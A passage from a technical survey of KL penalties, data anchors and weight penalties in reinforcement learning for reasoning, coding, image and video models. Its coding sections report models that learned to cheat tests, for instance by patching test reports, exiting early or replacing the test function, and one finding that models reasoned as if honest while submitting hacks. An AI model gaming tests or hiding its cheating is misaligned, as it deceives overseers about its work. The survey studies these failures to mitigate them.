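This approach needs the reward model's data to be broad, but the starting model need not be good. It also needs an estimate of which tokens that data supports. Dai and colleagues get one from a network that predicts both the reward and the next token. This network gives every token some probability, so in practice someone has to choose a cut-off for counting a token as supported. The proxy also misjudged about a quarter of the supported pairs, so a policy can still find errors to exploit within the supported region.

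## Reasoning and coding models trained with a weak KL penalty or none

In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check a model's work by comparing its final answer with the known one or by running its program against tests. Researchers call training on such checks reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and it has become the main way to improve reasoning in language models. Several teams that used it in 2025 weakened or dropped the KL penalty. The danger depends on how easily a model can fool the check, and software tests are much easier to fool than a comparison of two integers.

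### How training on checkable rewards works

The usual algorithm is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a simplified relative of PPO. The model writes a group of responses to each problem, perhaps 16, and a program gives each response a reward rᵢ, often 1 for correct and 0 for wrong. GRPO converts each reward into an advantage,

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − group mean)/(group standard deviation),

and makes the tokens of responses with positive advantages more likely. As in PPO, a clip limits how far each update can move the model from the version that wrote the responses. The original algorithm also has a KL penalty, which it adds to the training loss, whereas InstructGPT subtracted it from the reward.

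### Why teams dropped the penalty

*DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, drops the KL penalty, arguing that a model moves far from its starting point as it learns to write long chains of reasoning, so the restriction is "not necessary". To address reward hacking, it replaces the learned reward model with a rule that gives 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. The team also rewrote problems so that every answer was an integer, which made parsing errors less likely.

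DAPO's changes, which include removing the KL term, together raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 30% to 50%. The paper measures the effect of five other changes one at a time, but not that of removing the KL term, so these figures do not show whether removing it helped.

In *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model with a KL penalty in the loss, with one in the reward, and with neither. The model trained without a penalty had the best average score on three benchmarks and wrote the longest responses. They also argue that the penalty slows training, uses computing power and adds a setting to tune.

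Their main runs had unusually few restraints. They took one optimisation step per batch of fresh responses, so the model being updated was identical to the one that had written the responses, and PPO's clipping had no effect. They also used AdamW without weight decay. Training was still stable, which shows that a model can be trained without a KL penalty or clipping when the reward is accurate. This may not hold for a learned reward model, which has more errors to exploit.

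Hu and colleagues removed problems that their rule could not grade reliably, such as proofs and multiple-choice questions. They claim that such a simple reward leaves no room for hacking, which is a little too strong because faulty reasoning that happens to reach the right answer still earns the full reward.

*UloRL* (2025) followed DAPO in removing the KL penalty, and *GLM-4.5* (2025) left it out of training on mathematics, code and science, where the paper describes the reward as highly precise. In December, *Olmo 3* (2025) called the removal common practice and explained that it let the model change more freely without making training unstable or causing over-optimisation. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) keeps the penalty but notes that a weak one, or none, can work better in domains such as mathematics.

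### The case for keeping it

One argument for the penalty is that it limits forgetting, since Shenfeld and colleagues found that models forgot more of their old tasks when the KL divergence was larger. Open-Reasoner-Zero showed no obvious forgetting, however. Its 32-billion-parameter model rose from 83.3% to 84.9% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and from 55.1% to 74.4% on a harder version. Reasoning helps on both tests, and their questions have definite answers, so they might miss losses in other skills, such as conversation.

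The argument that a KL penalty stabilises training has better support. Large training systems often save time by training on responses that an older version of the model wrote. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) found in *A Comedy of Estimators* that a KL penalty can stabilise this kind of training. The length of training may also matter. In *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) cite ProRL, a project that kept the penalty for long runs but periodically reset the reference model so that the penalty did not tie the model to its original state.

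Reports from 2026 describe more work on the checks themselves. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes coding agents that passed tests by recovering solutions left in their working environment or by downloading them. Its developers added training examples about this behaviour before reinforcement learning, cleaned up the environments, screened them for exploits and audited the model throughout training. These measures address particular faults in the reward, which a KL penalty does not fix.

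### A hack that reads as normal text

Suppose the reference model cheats on a coding task with probability q, and cheating earns 1 more reward than not cheating. The reward-tilted distribution multiplies the odds of cheating by e^(1/β), so the probability p at the optimum satisfies

log[p/(1 − p)] = log[q/(1 − q)] + 1/β.

*How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026), a study of image generators, derives the same formula for the share of outputs that pass a right-or-wrong check.

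If the reference model cheats 1% of the time, its odds of cheating are 1 to 99. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies those odds by about 22,000, to roughly 222 to 1, and cheats 99.6% of the time. At β = 0.5, it multiplies them by only 7.4 and cheats 6.9% of the time.

| β | Reference cheats 0.01% | Reference cheats 1% | Reference cheats 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 68.8% | 99.6% | 99.96% |
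| 0.2 | 1.5% | 60.0% | 94.3% |
| 0.5 | 0.07% | 6.9% | 45.1% |
| 1 | 0.03% | 2.7% | 23.2% |

The same formula applies to solving a problem as to cheating. At β = 0.5, a model that initially solves a problem 1% of the time can reach only 6.9%. A penalty strong enough to suppress a rare hack therefore suppresses rare correct solutions just as much, which helps explain why teams that wanted new reasoning skills removed the penalty.

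The KL penalty depends on how unlikely a response is under the reference model, and a hack can be quite likely. Reliably producing 200 tokens of gibberish, each with a probability of one in a thousand under the reference model, would give a KL divergence of about 200 × 6.9 ≈ 1,380 nats. A program that cheats its tests is ordinary code, and the reference model would write much the same lines if it were cheating. The divergence therefore comes only from making cheating more likely, which adds at most 4.6 nats for a hack with a reference probability of 1%.

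A commenter on an online forum has made a similar point, arguing that the KL penalty works mostly at the level of sentences. It keeps the text natural but does little to restrain a model's plans, on this view, so the model may write elegant paragraphs that lead to a blatant hack. The commenter is right about any hack that is already fairly likely under the reference model. The penalty also applies to plans, because it depends on the probability of the whole response, and a plan that the reference model would almost never choose is penalized heavily. But an unusual plan is penalized only once, while strange wording is penalized at every token.

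*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) concludes that a KL penalty limits how much a model changes but not the direction of the change. The paper derives the limit for a reward between 0 and 1, where the total gain in reward cannot exceed 1. Under exact gradient ascent from the reference model, β times the KL divergence cannot exceed that gain, so the divergence stays below 1/β. At β = 0.1, the limit is 10 nats, more than twice what a model needs to go from using a hack 1% of the time to using it routinely.

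### Honest solutions and hacks on the same problem

Most coding problems allow both an honest solution and a hack, and both receive the same reward if they pass the tests. The tilted distribution multiplies their probabilities by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same as in the reference model, whatever the value of β. If the reference model solves an easy problem half the time and cheats 1% of the time, cheating makes up about 2% of the passing responses at the optimum. If it solves a hard problem 0.1% of the time and also cheats 1% of the time, cheating makes up about 91% of them.

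Training without a KL penalty can raise or lower the ratio of hacks to honest solutions relative to the reference model. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) examined this in a small model that shares its weights across problems. In one setting, sharing made hacks rarer than the reference model's ratio would predict, and raising the KL coefficient β to 0.3 removed this benefit and cut accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%. In other settings, sharing made hacks more common. With plain gradient descent, changing the task raised hacks from 5.1% to 100% and cut accuracy from 92.6% to zero. A strong KL penalty would have helped there. The paper's judgement that KL "is not a free defense" seems right, because the penalty helps only when the reference model's mix of honest and dishonest solutions is better than the mix training would reach without it.

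The reference model may already have learned to cheat, in which case a KL penalty toward it would preserve the cheating too. *Countdown-Code* (2026) found that hacking already latent before reinforcement learning can grow catastrophically during it, even in weak models. It also cites ImpossibleBench, a set of coding tasks that can be passed only by cheating, on which frontier models cheated up to 76% of the time.

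### Coding models that learned to cheat tests

The most direct test of different KL strengths is in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, by Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute. They trained models on competition programming problems in an environment with three deliberate weaknesses. A program could return an object that counted as equal to anything, exit with a success code before the tests ran, or add a file that changed the test report to "passed". Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved only about 5% of the problems, which were chosen to be hard so that honest solutions would be rare. Passing the tests earned four times as much reward as using the required format.

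In their main experiment, Golechha and colleagues trained two Olmo models and two GPT-OSS models, with 7 to 120 billion parameters, at β = 0, 0.005 and 0.02. The instructions described the hacks and told the models not to use them. All four models learned to hack at most of these settings. In further runs with the 32-billion-parameter Olmo model, which included β = 0.1, lower values led to faster and more consistent hacking. The penalty delayed hacking but did not reliably prevent it. The formula predicts this failure at the weaker settings. At β = 0.02, one unit of extra reward multiplies the odds of a hack by e⁵⁰, so the optimal policy almost always hacks, even if the reference model very rarely does.

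The penalty also had an unexpected effect on the models' written reasoning. In the 7-billion-parameter Olmo model, hacking rates were similar at β = 0 and β = 0.02, but with the penalty, the model more often reasoned as if it were solving the problem honestly and then submitted a hack. Golechha and colleagues say they have not done enough runs to be sure of the cause. One possible explanation is that the penalty adds up across tokens, and reasoning openly about a hack changes many more tokens than keeping the usual reasoning and changing only the final code. If so, a KL penalty could make cheating harder to detect by reading a model's reasoning.

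In a second experiment, the models learned about the hacks from about 70,000 synthetic documents instead of from their instructions. With no KL penalty (β = 0), both Olmo models learned to hack and neither GPT-OSS model did. Removing the penalty therefore does not guarantee hacking, because the model must also happen to use the hack often enough during training for the reward to reinforce it.

*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) used a similar design with four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. It used no KL penalty when the instructions described the hacks, and a KL penalty with β = 0.01 when the models had learned about the hacks from documents. To check the automatic labels, the researchers read 400 submissions from later experiments that had been labeled as hacks, and confirmed all 400.

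In a December 2025 benchmark of training interventions, researchers gave Qwen 3 4B medium and hard programming problems and the name of the function that would run the tests. They did not tell the model that it could replace this function with its own. Before training, it cheated or tried to in 0.09% of responses. It found the loophole after about 80 to 100 steps of GRPO, and after 200 steps it cheated in about 79% of responses to new problems. In another 14%, it solved the problem but replaced the test function anyway. A model trained without the loophole cheated about 0% of the time.

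The benchmark compared other remedies, not KL strengths, but the formula allows a rough estimate of the penalty required. If such a hack added 1 to the reward, keeping it below 10% at the optimum would require a β of about 0.21. The same β would limit the success rate to about 55% on a problem that the model initially solved 1% of the time. Some developers might accept this large loss in performance if they could not repair the tests.

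The KL penalty also did little to prevent reward hacking when the reward came from a judge model, a common choice for tasks with no exact check. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B against a judge based on Qwen3-14B, with KL weights of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. Reward hacking was similar at every weight when a stronger judge scored the trained models.

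### Limiting the damage without repairing the proxy

In *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026) object to the whole approach of keeping the trained model near a reference model. They say it suppresses valuable improvements and hides the question of what the model should be optimising, while training still optimises the same faulty proxy, just not as far.

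Their alternative considers every reward function within a distance δ of the learned one. For each, it measures how far the policy falls short of the best policy for that reward, and it minimises the largest shortfall. In the version they use for training, the worst-case reward function adds all of δ to a single response that has a high proxy reward but that the policy rarely gives. The algorithm therefore adds a bonus that keeps the policy from neglecting such responses. The trained policy's true reward, measured by a gold model, peaked at 1.43, compared with 1.27 for GRPO and 1.20 for PPO. Stopping GRPO or PPO early could not have closed this gap, because these are peak values.

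This is good evidence that changing the objective can achieve more than limiting how far training goes. But the new method does not fix the proxy either, since it still uses the learned reward to rank responses. If a convincing hack ranks near the top, the method will keep some probability on it. The theory also implies that as δ grows, the best policy gives every possible response the same probability, and almost all of those responses are nonsense. In practice, the algorithm only uses responses that the model produces, and Wang and colleagues use the KL divergence to decide how large δ should be. Some link to the pretrained model is therefore still useful. Coste and colleagues likewise got their best results by combining a better proxy with a small KL penalty.

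### When the code does not apply the intended penalty

A KL penalty can also fail because the code applies something else. Nobody can sum over all possible responses, so training code estimates the divergence from samples. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) lists the common estimators. With π for the trained model and ρ for the reference model, they are

k1 = log(π/ρ), k2 = ½[log(π/ρ)]², k3 = ρ/π − 1 + log(π/ρ).

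InstructGPT used k1, and DeepSeekMath, the paper that introduced GRPO, used k3. Both equal the KL divergence when averaged over samples from π, but k3 has the advantage that it is never negative and usually varies less from sample to sample than k1.

An accurate estimate of the KL divergence can still push the weights in the wrong direction. Changing the weights alters both the estimator's value for each response and how often the model produces that response. When the estimator is part of the loss, automatic differentiation accounts for only the first effect.

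With k1, there is no penalty. The term's gradient is ∇log π, which doesn't depend on the reference model. It averages to zero over the model's own outputs because the probabilities must sum to one, so the term adds only noise.

With k3, each response contributes (1 − ρ/π)∇log π. Averaged over samples from π, this becomes −Σ ρ∇log π, which is the gradient of the reverse divergence, KL(ρ‖π). Unlike the intended penalty, this one strongly penalizes dropping outputs that the reference model often produced and only weakly penalizes new ones. If a hack becomes 50 times more likely than under the reference model, the correct multiplier of ∇log π is ln(50) ≈ 3.9, but k3 gives 0.98 and can never exceed 1. Liu and colleagues describe k3 as an approximation that works only while the two models are close.

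| Estimator | Place in the code | Average gradient | Training runs by Shah and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | reward | correct | stable |
| k1 | loss | zero | unstable |
| k2 | loss | correct if the whole response counts as one action | not tested |
| k3 | reward | wrong | collapsed |
| k3 | loss, as in GRPO | that of the reversed divergence | stable |

Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 7,500 mathematics problems. Models trained with the correct gradient did better on both mathematics and other tasks. The researchers also say that gradient errors have spread to widely used public libraries.

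GRPO also weakens the penalty by dividing the reward, but not the KL term, by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. When rewards are 0 or 1, that standard deviation is at most 0.5, so the division at least doubles the weight of the reward relative to the penalty.

In the earlier example, the reference model uses the hack 1% of the time and β = 0.5. If a single token decides whether the response cheats, the intended penalty holds the hack to 6.9%. With k3 in the loss, the rate settles at 51%. With the correct gradient but normalised rewards, it settles at about 38% for large groups, and with both k3 in the loss and normalised rewards, at about 80%. The reversed divergence can also be stricter than the intended penalty. At β = 0.1 and without normalisation, it allows 90% instead of 99.6%, because it penalises the loss of honest responses more heavily.

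Code that trains a model on responses from an older version of it should also weight each sample by the ratio of its probability under the current model to its probability under the older one. Liu and colleagues say implementations commonly omit this weight for KL terms in the loss. *DeepSeek-V3.2* adds it to the k3 estimator and reports that this removes the systematic error in the gradient.

A reported failure of the KL penalty may therefore come from a run that applied a different penalty, or none. Developers can check by measuring the divergence separately, averaging the k1 estimator over fresh responses. If raising β does not reduce the divergence, the code is probably wrong. However, even a correctly implemented penalty is far too weak to stop a plausible hack at β = 0.02 or below.

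## KL penalties and data anchors in image and video generators

Most image and video generators are diffusion or flow models, which do not give a probability for a finished picture as language models do for a text. So developers compare the trained model with the reference model at each step of generation.

### A penalty on each denoising step

Both kinds of model start from random noise and remove it gradually. To train a flow model, developers mix a real picture x₀ with Gaussian noise x₁,

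xₜ = (1 − t)x₀ + t·x₁,

at a random t between 0 and 1. The network receives the mixture, the value of t and the prompt, and learns to predict x₁ − x₀, the direction from the picture to the noise. To make a new picture, the software starts with pure noise at t = 1, moves a short way against the predicted direction, and repeats until t = 0.

A flow model normally adds no randomness after the initial noise, but reinforcement learning needs varied attempts to compare. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, therefore add fresh Gaussian noise at every step and correct the direction so that the pictures keep the same overall distribution. Each step then draws the next, slightly cleaner picture from a Gaussian whose mean μ depends on the network and whose standard deviation s does not. For two such Gaussians,

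KL = ‖μ_trained − μ_reference‖²/(2s²).

To compute the penalty, developers run both networks on the same half-finished picture, scale the squared difference between their predictions, and add up the results over all steps.

*DPOK* (Fan, Watkins and colleagues, 2023) was an early paper to use this sum, and it proves that the sum is never smaller than the KL divergence between the two models' distributions of finished pictures. The sum also counts differences between the half-finished pictures, so it can be above zero even when both models reach the same finished pictures by different routes. A penalty on the sum can therefore be stricter than a penalty on the finished pictures alone.

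The size of the KL penalty also depends on how much noise the software adds. In Flow-GRPO's formula, the penalty for a given change in the network is proportional to (a/2 + 1/a)², where a sets the noise level. Lowering a from 0.7 to 0.1 makes the penalty for the same change about 32 times as large, so divergences from runs with different noise levels can't be compared directly.

### Better pictures at the same reward

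Fan and colleagues tested the KL penalty by training Stable Diffusion 1.5 on a single prompt, "A green colored rabbit". The proxy was ImageReward, a model that predicts human ratings. Without the penalty, some pictures had over-saturated colours and unnatural shapes. With it, the model scored well on both ImageReward and a separate aesthetic score. One prompt is weak evidence, but another of their runs shows that the penalty did not prevent useful change. The original model tended to draw whiskey for the prompt "Four roses", because a whiskey brand has that name, but it drew flowers after training with the penalty.

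Liu and colleagues ran a larger test on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. Their proxies included GenEval, a rule-based score that uses an object detector to check the number, colour and position of objects, and the accuracy of written text in the picture. They measured quality on separate prompts with models not used in training, such as DeQA, which scores images for distortion and damaged texture.

| Training | Score on the task | DeQA | Aesthetic score | ImageReward |
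|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.63 (GenEval), 0.59 (text) | 4.07 | 5.39 | 0.87 |
| GenEval, no KL penalty | 0.95 | 2.77 | 4.93 | 0.44 |
| GenEval, with KL penalty | 0.95 | 4.01 | 5.25 | 1.03 |
| Text, no KL penalty | 0.93 | 3.66 | 5.13 | 0.58 |
| Text, with KL penalty | 0.92 | 4.06 | 5.32 | 0.95 |

The penalised models earned almost the same proxy reward as the unpenalised ones and made much better images. Training took longer, but Liu and colleagues conclude that the penalty is not equivalent to early stopping, whereas Gao and colleagues found that it was for language models. *dFlowGRPO* (2026) reports a similar result for a different type of flow model, which scored 0.93 on GenEval with or without the penalty but did better on most other rewards with it.

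The difference from the language model result probably comes from the reward. GenEval can score a crisp picture and a blurry one equally. The reward-tilted distribution keeps the reference model's odds between outputs with equal rewards, so the penalty favours the crisp picture, while the unpenalised objective doesn't distinguish between them. A reward model that grades overall quality, like the proxies of Gao and colleagues, produces fewer ties for the penalty to break. When Liu and colleagues trained on PickScore, a reward model of this kind, quality did not decline without the penalty, but the pictures converged on one style and different starting noise gave nearly identical results. The penalty prevented this loss of variety.

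In *Explore or Converge?*, Yan, Peng and colleagues (2026) found a smaller benefit. They trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on an aesthetic score and compared methods once each had reached about 6.0. DPOK's pictures scored 0.643 on a diversity measure, close to the original model's 0.646, while those from DDPO, a similar method without a KL penalty, scored 0.601. DPOK also scored slightly higher than DDPO on two models of human preference but lower on a third, ImageReward. Both methods scored below the original model on all three, so the penalty reduced the damage here but did not prevent it.

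### Penalising only suspicious pictures

A KL penalty on every picture slows learning. As the trained model improves, it moves away from the fixed reference model, and the penalty can grow until it outweighs the reward. The penalty also discourages good pictures that the reference model rarely made, just as it discourages rare correct solutions in reasoning models. In *GARDO*, He, Ye and colleagues (2025) argue that only pictures with misleading rewards need a penalty.

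To find them, they calculate the share of a batch that each picture beats on the proxy reward, then subtract the average share it beats on two other reward models, an aesthetic score and ImageReward. A picture that beats 90% of the batch on legible text but only 20% and 30% on the others gets a value of 0.9 − 0.25 = 0.65. At first, the KL penalty applies only to the 10% of pictures with the highest values.

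The method then raises that percentage when the batch's average value exceeds every average in a recent window, and lowers it when the average falls below them all. This rule looks flawed because the average responds to ties between pictures, not to how much the reward models disagree. Without ties, a picture beats just under half of its batch on average, whichever reward model scores it.

GARDO also replaces the reference with a copy of the current model whenever the KL loss passes 0.0001, or after 100 updates at the latest, much as ProRL did for language models. This keeps the penalty from halting progress, but any hack the model has already learned becomes part of the reference. Like PPO's built-in restraint, the penalty then limits how fast the model changes but not how far it can eventually move from the original. A third component rewards variety by multiplying the advantage of each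 above-average picture by its distance from the most similar picture in its group.

The table shows results after 2,000 updates on GenEval. It omits the aesthetic score and ImageReward, which He et al. also report as unseen measures, because the method uses both to choose which pictures to penalise.

| Training | GenEval | PickScore | ClipScore | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.63 | 22.40 | 28.2 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
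| No KL penalty | 0.95 | 21.92 | 28.4 | 6.73 | 15.60 |
| KL penalty on every picture, β = 0.01 | 0.81 | 22.50 | 28.7 | 10.17 | 21.73 |
| GARDO without the variety component | 0.95 | 22.10 | 28.6 | 8.61 | 19.98 |
| GARDO | 0.95 | 22.34 | 29.4 | 9.27 | 24.95 |

GARDO learned as fast as unpenalised training and lost much less quality as measured by HPSv3, a model of human preferences, though it still scored below the original model. The uniform penalty gave the best PickScore and HPSv3 results but a much lower GenEval score. A uniform penalty can score higher on GenEval with longer training, which is how Liu and colleagues reached 0.95. The ablation tests selective penalties and reference resets only together, so we can't tell from it which mattered more.

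A strong KL penalty can limit what a model learns. He et al. trained models to draw one to nine objects and then asked for ten. The original model succeeded 1% of the time. Training with a uniform penalty raised this to 9% at β = 0.04 and 27% at β = 0.01. Models trained without a penalty reached 28%, and those trained with GARDO reached 38%.

A uniform penalty delayed some of the damage with a different training algorithm, DiffusionNFT. Between 400 and 1,200 updates, the GenEval score rose from 0.72 to 0.90, but HPSv3 fell from 11.51 to 10.04 and PickScore dropped below the original model's level. An unpenalised run that reached 0.94 on GenEval scored only 5.66 on HPSv3.

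Later methods vary the same ideas. *Astrolabe* (2026) uses disagreement between reward rankings to choose which videos to penalise. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) changes the reference to the pretrained model with classifier-free guidance, a technique that strengthens the prompt's influence and usually gives better pictures. This avoids pulling the trained model back toward the weaker pictures that the pretrained model makes without guidance.

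### A video model anchored to real data

Developers can also limit how far a generator drifts by continuing its original training on real pictures or videos while they optimise the reward. *Data-regularized Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models at Scale* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) treats such a data anchor as a KL penalty in the opposite direction, from the data to the generator. The anchor needs no frozen reference model, and in principle it discourages the generator from ceasing to produce anything common in the data.

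In *CORE* (September 2026), Su, Han and colleagues tested a data anchor on Wan2.1, a video generator with 1.3 billion parameters. Their reward model scored videos in a compressed, still-noisy form, which avoids the computation needed to produce finished frames. They trained the reward model on pairs of better and worse videos, froze it, and updated the generator by following the reward model's gradient directly.

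Without the anchor, the reward approached its maximum within about 20 updates. The videos began to blur around step 15, showed grid-like patterns by step 24 and had collapsed by step 100. With the anchor, the decline was much slower:

| Step | Reward | Dynamic degree | Imaging quality | Subject consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.636 | 68.06 | 67.91 | 96.35 |
| 500 | 0.673 | 54.17 | 67.07 | 97.04 |
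| 1,000 | 0.742 | 27.78 | 64.23 | 97.59 |

Dynamic degree, the percentage of test videos with clear motion, fell from 49% to 20% on a set of 72 test videos. Subject consistency rose only because a subject that hardly moves looks the same from frame to frame. At step 500, the reward model scored generated videos higher than real ones, with averages of 0.753 and 0.554.

The anchor probably slowed the visible collapse because blur and grid patterns are unlike anything in the real videos, while a sharp video with little movement is ordinary. If the share of moving videos falls from 68% to 28% and nothing else changes, the KL divergence from the old mix to the new one is only about 0.35 nats. Damage to the texture of every frame would raise it far more. The constraint had little effect on a hack made of normal outputs, as with a coding model that cheats in ordinary-looking code.

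The experiment does not show how reliably this happens. In another frozen-reward run in the same paper, dynamic degree was still about 68 at step 500, but imaging quality had already fallen to 60. A training curve for an anchored run also shows no clear rise in reward over 2,500 updates.

Choi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models via Velocity Matching*, give further evidence that the reward was at fault. They trained the same video model without an anchor on scores for text alignment, visual quality and motion quality, and dynamic degree, the benchmark's measure of motion, fell from 54.17 to 2.78. Replacing the visual-quality score with a human-preference score raised dynamic degree only to 5.56. When they added a reward for movement, dynamic degree reached 75.00 and the overall benchmark score rose above the original model's. The gain in dynamic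 degree is less surprising because the movement reward and the benchmark both track pixels between frames, but the result shows that training could preserve motion without an anchor. The overall score was similar with an anchor (84.17) and without one (84.37).

### Updating the reward model alongside the generator

Su and colleagues attribute reward hacking to the frozen reward model, which isn't trained on the videos the generator produces as it changes. For each generator update, their method, CORE, makes ten updates to the part of the reward model that assigns scores. This part learns to rank a good real video above both the generator's latest attempt and a poor real video. Without the comparison between real videos, it could simply learn to tell real videos from generated ones.

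Updating the reward model was not enough, and the generator's objective had to change too. In two runs that pushed the generator toward a fixed high score, dynamic degree first rose above 80, then fell to 19.44 by step 750 in one and 16.67 by step 450 in the other. CORE instead gives a generated video no extra reward for scoring higher than the real video for the same prompt. From the same starting point, dynamic degree was 69.44 after 100 updates with this relative target, compared with 56.94 with the fixed target. Adding a term that pulls the generated video's features in the reward model toward those of the real video raised dynamic degree by another 12 to 15 points.

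The full method reached a dynamic degree of 86.72 and raised the total benchmark score from 83.96 to 84.92. Some of the added motion comes from the last term, which makes the generator copy camera and object movement from the training videos. Imaging quality was 64.40, below the original model's 67.91 and almost the same as after 1,000 steps of training against the frozen reward. The paper's full list of runs gives an imaging quality of about 61 for the full method. CORE therefore prevented the loss of motion but not the loss of image quality.

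## An L2 penalty on the weights of a four-step image generator

A diffusion model usually needs 25 or more steps to make a good picture. To make a faster generator, developers normally use distillation, which trains a new model to match the slow model's pictures in a few steps. In *Reward-Instruct*, Luo, Hu and colleagues (2025) instead trained a four-step generator on rewards alone, with an L2-SP penalty to keep its weights near the pretrained ones. They first called the method R0, and the March 2025 version of the paper was titled *Rewards Are Enough for Fast Photo-Realistic Text-to-image Generation*.

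### The training loss

The generator starts as an exact copy of the pretrained diffusion model, with weights θ₀. Running this copy in only four steps gives blurry pictures, so staying close to θ₀ does not by itself mean staying close to good pictures. Each update takes a prompt, generates a picture x in four steps and lowers the loss

L = −Σᵢ ωᵢRᵢ(x)/‖∂Rᵢ/∂x‖ + ω_cfg·L_cfg + ω_reg·‖θ − θ₀‖².

The Rᵢ are reward models such as HPS, ImageReward and the CLIP score, which measures how well a picture matches its prompt. Training backpropagates their gradients through the picture and the generation steps to the weights. *TDM-R1*, a later method for few-step generators, notes that this approach can't use rewards with no gradient, such as object counts or a person's yes-or-no verdict.

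The divisor is the length of the reward's gradient with respect to the picture, and training treats it as a constant. The strength of each reward's pull on the picture therefore depends only on its chosen weight ωᵢ. Without the division, the reward with the steepest gradient could dominate the others. The division also means that a trick that raises a score very steeply pulls no harder than an ordinary improvement. However, the pull does not weaken as a reward approaches its maximum, so the L2 penalty has to do more to bring training to a halt.

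The guidance term, L_cfg, uses the pretrained model as another source of reward. The software adds noise to the finished picture to get xₜ, then compares the pretrained model's predictions with and without the prompt. The difference gives a direction g, and moving xₜ along g makes it match the prompt better. The loss is ‖xₜ − (xₜ + g)‖², with xₜ + g held constant, so its gradient with respect to xₜ is −2g and gradient descent moves the picture along g.

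Most of the reward models were trained on small images, for example 224 × 224 pixels. A 1024 × 1024 image has about 21 times as many pixels, and shrinking it for the reward model removes much of its fine detail. For large images, Luo and colleagues add a second guidance term that compares the original diffusion model with a copy fine-tuned on low-resolution images. By Bayes' rule, the difference between the two models' predictions gives the direction that raises the odds that an image is high-resolution. This term accounts for detail that the reward models miss, which a penalty on the weights cannot do.

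A variant called R0+ also scores the clean image that the generator predicts at a randomly chosen intermediate step. It learns faster than R0 and avoids backpropagating through the whole generator.

### Random noise in the generation steps

At each step, the network estimates the noise in the unfinished picture, removes it and puts a smaller amount back. The software can put back the noise that the network estimated, which makes the process deterministic, or draw fresh noise. Random η-sampling mixes the two:

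noise put back = η·ε_θ + √(1 − η²)·ε,

where ε_θ is the estimated noise, ε is fresh Gaussian noise, and η is a random number between 0 and 1. The squares of the two coefficients add up to one, so the mixture has the right variance as long as the estimated noise does. Since η² averages one third, two thirds of the variance comes from fresh noise on average.

With random η-sampling, the generator must get high rewards along many different paths, so a solution that depends on one exact series of unfinished pictures will do badly on average. But no noise is added after the last step, so the reward models always score a clean picture. Over-saturated colours can raise the score on every path, and random η-sampling does not discourage them.

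Random η-sampling differs from a Langevin update because its noise affects only the picture in progress. Langevin noise changes the weights, and the next update starts from the changed weights. The noise in η-sampling alters the average reward being maximised, but training is still optimisation and does not sample from a distribution over weights.

The abstract of the NeurIPS 2025 version of *Reward-Instruct* describes the method differently, as "directly sampling from a reward-tilted parameter distribution". If the prior is Gaussian, training with the L2-SP penalty finds only the peak of such a distribution, and sampling from it would require noise in the weights. The abstract mentions neither a Gaussian prior nor noise in the weights, and R0's published algorithm ends each iteration with an ordinary gradient step, so R0's results are evidence about a weight penalty, not about Langevin noise.

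### Diff-Instruct++ and its KL penalty

Weijian Luo (2024), in *Diff-Instruct++*, had already trained one-step generators on a reward with a KL penalty. A one-step generator turns a latent into a picture directly, so developers cannot add up the penalty over denoising steps. Training only needs the penalty's gradient, however. For a picture x, the gradient of the loss is

−∇r(x) + β[∇log p_θ(x) − ∇log p_ref(x)],

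where p_θ is the generator's distribution of pictures and p_ref the reference model's. Gradient descent moves the picture toward higher reward, away from places where the generator's pictures are already crowded, and toward places where the reference model's pictures are common.

These densities are hard to work with for clean pictures, which occupy a thin slice of the space of all possible pixel values. Diff-Instruct++ therefore adds noise to the pictures and compares the two distributions at every noise level t. The result is the integral KL divergence,

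∫ w(t)·KL(p_θ,t‖p_ref,t) dt,

where w(t) sets the weight of each level. The pretrained diffusion model already supplies the reference gradient at every level. To estimate the generator's own gradient, Diff-Instruct++ uses another diffusion model, called the teaching assistant, which starts as a copy of the pretrained one. Between generator updates, the software retrains it on the generator's latest pictures. The L2-SP penalty avoids all this extra work, because it only needs a stored copy of the starting weights.

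The two methods are otherwise similar. Luo proves that distilling a model with classifier-free guidance amounts to adding a hidden reward, which measures how much more likely a noisy picture is with the prompt than without it. The guidance strength equals 1 + 1/β, so a strength of 7.5 corresponds to a β of about 0.15. By Bayes' rule, the hidden reward is the log-probability of the prompt given the noisy picture, plus a constant. The guidance term in Reward-Instruct also raises this log-probability. The main difference is that one method limits the distance between distributions of pictures and the other limits the distance between weights.

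In Luo's own experiments, with ImageReward as the training reward, the best one-step generator scored 1.24 on ImageReward and 6.19 on an aesthetic score. The generators still made simple mistakes, which Luo attributes to the imperfect reward and possibly to insufficient tuning. The Reward-Instruct team reports that the reward gradients in Diff-Instruct++ dominated the KL term, and that the method collapsed when they trained it on HPS v2.1. They conclude that rewards matter most in training few-step generators and that distillation losses are unnecessary. The KL penalty may instead have been too weak for this reward. A larger β might have prevented the collapse, but it would also have slowed the gain in reward.

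### Later changes to the KL penalty

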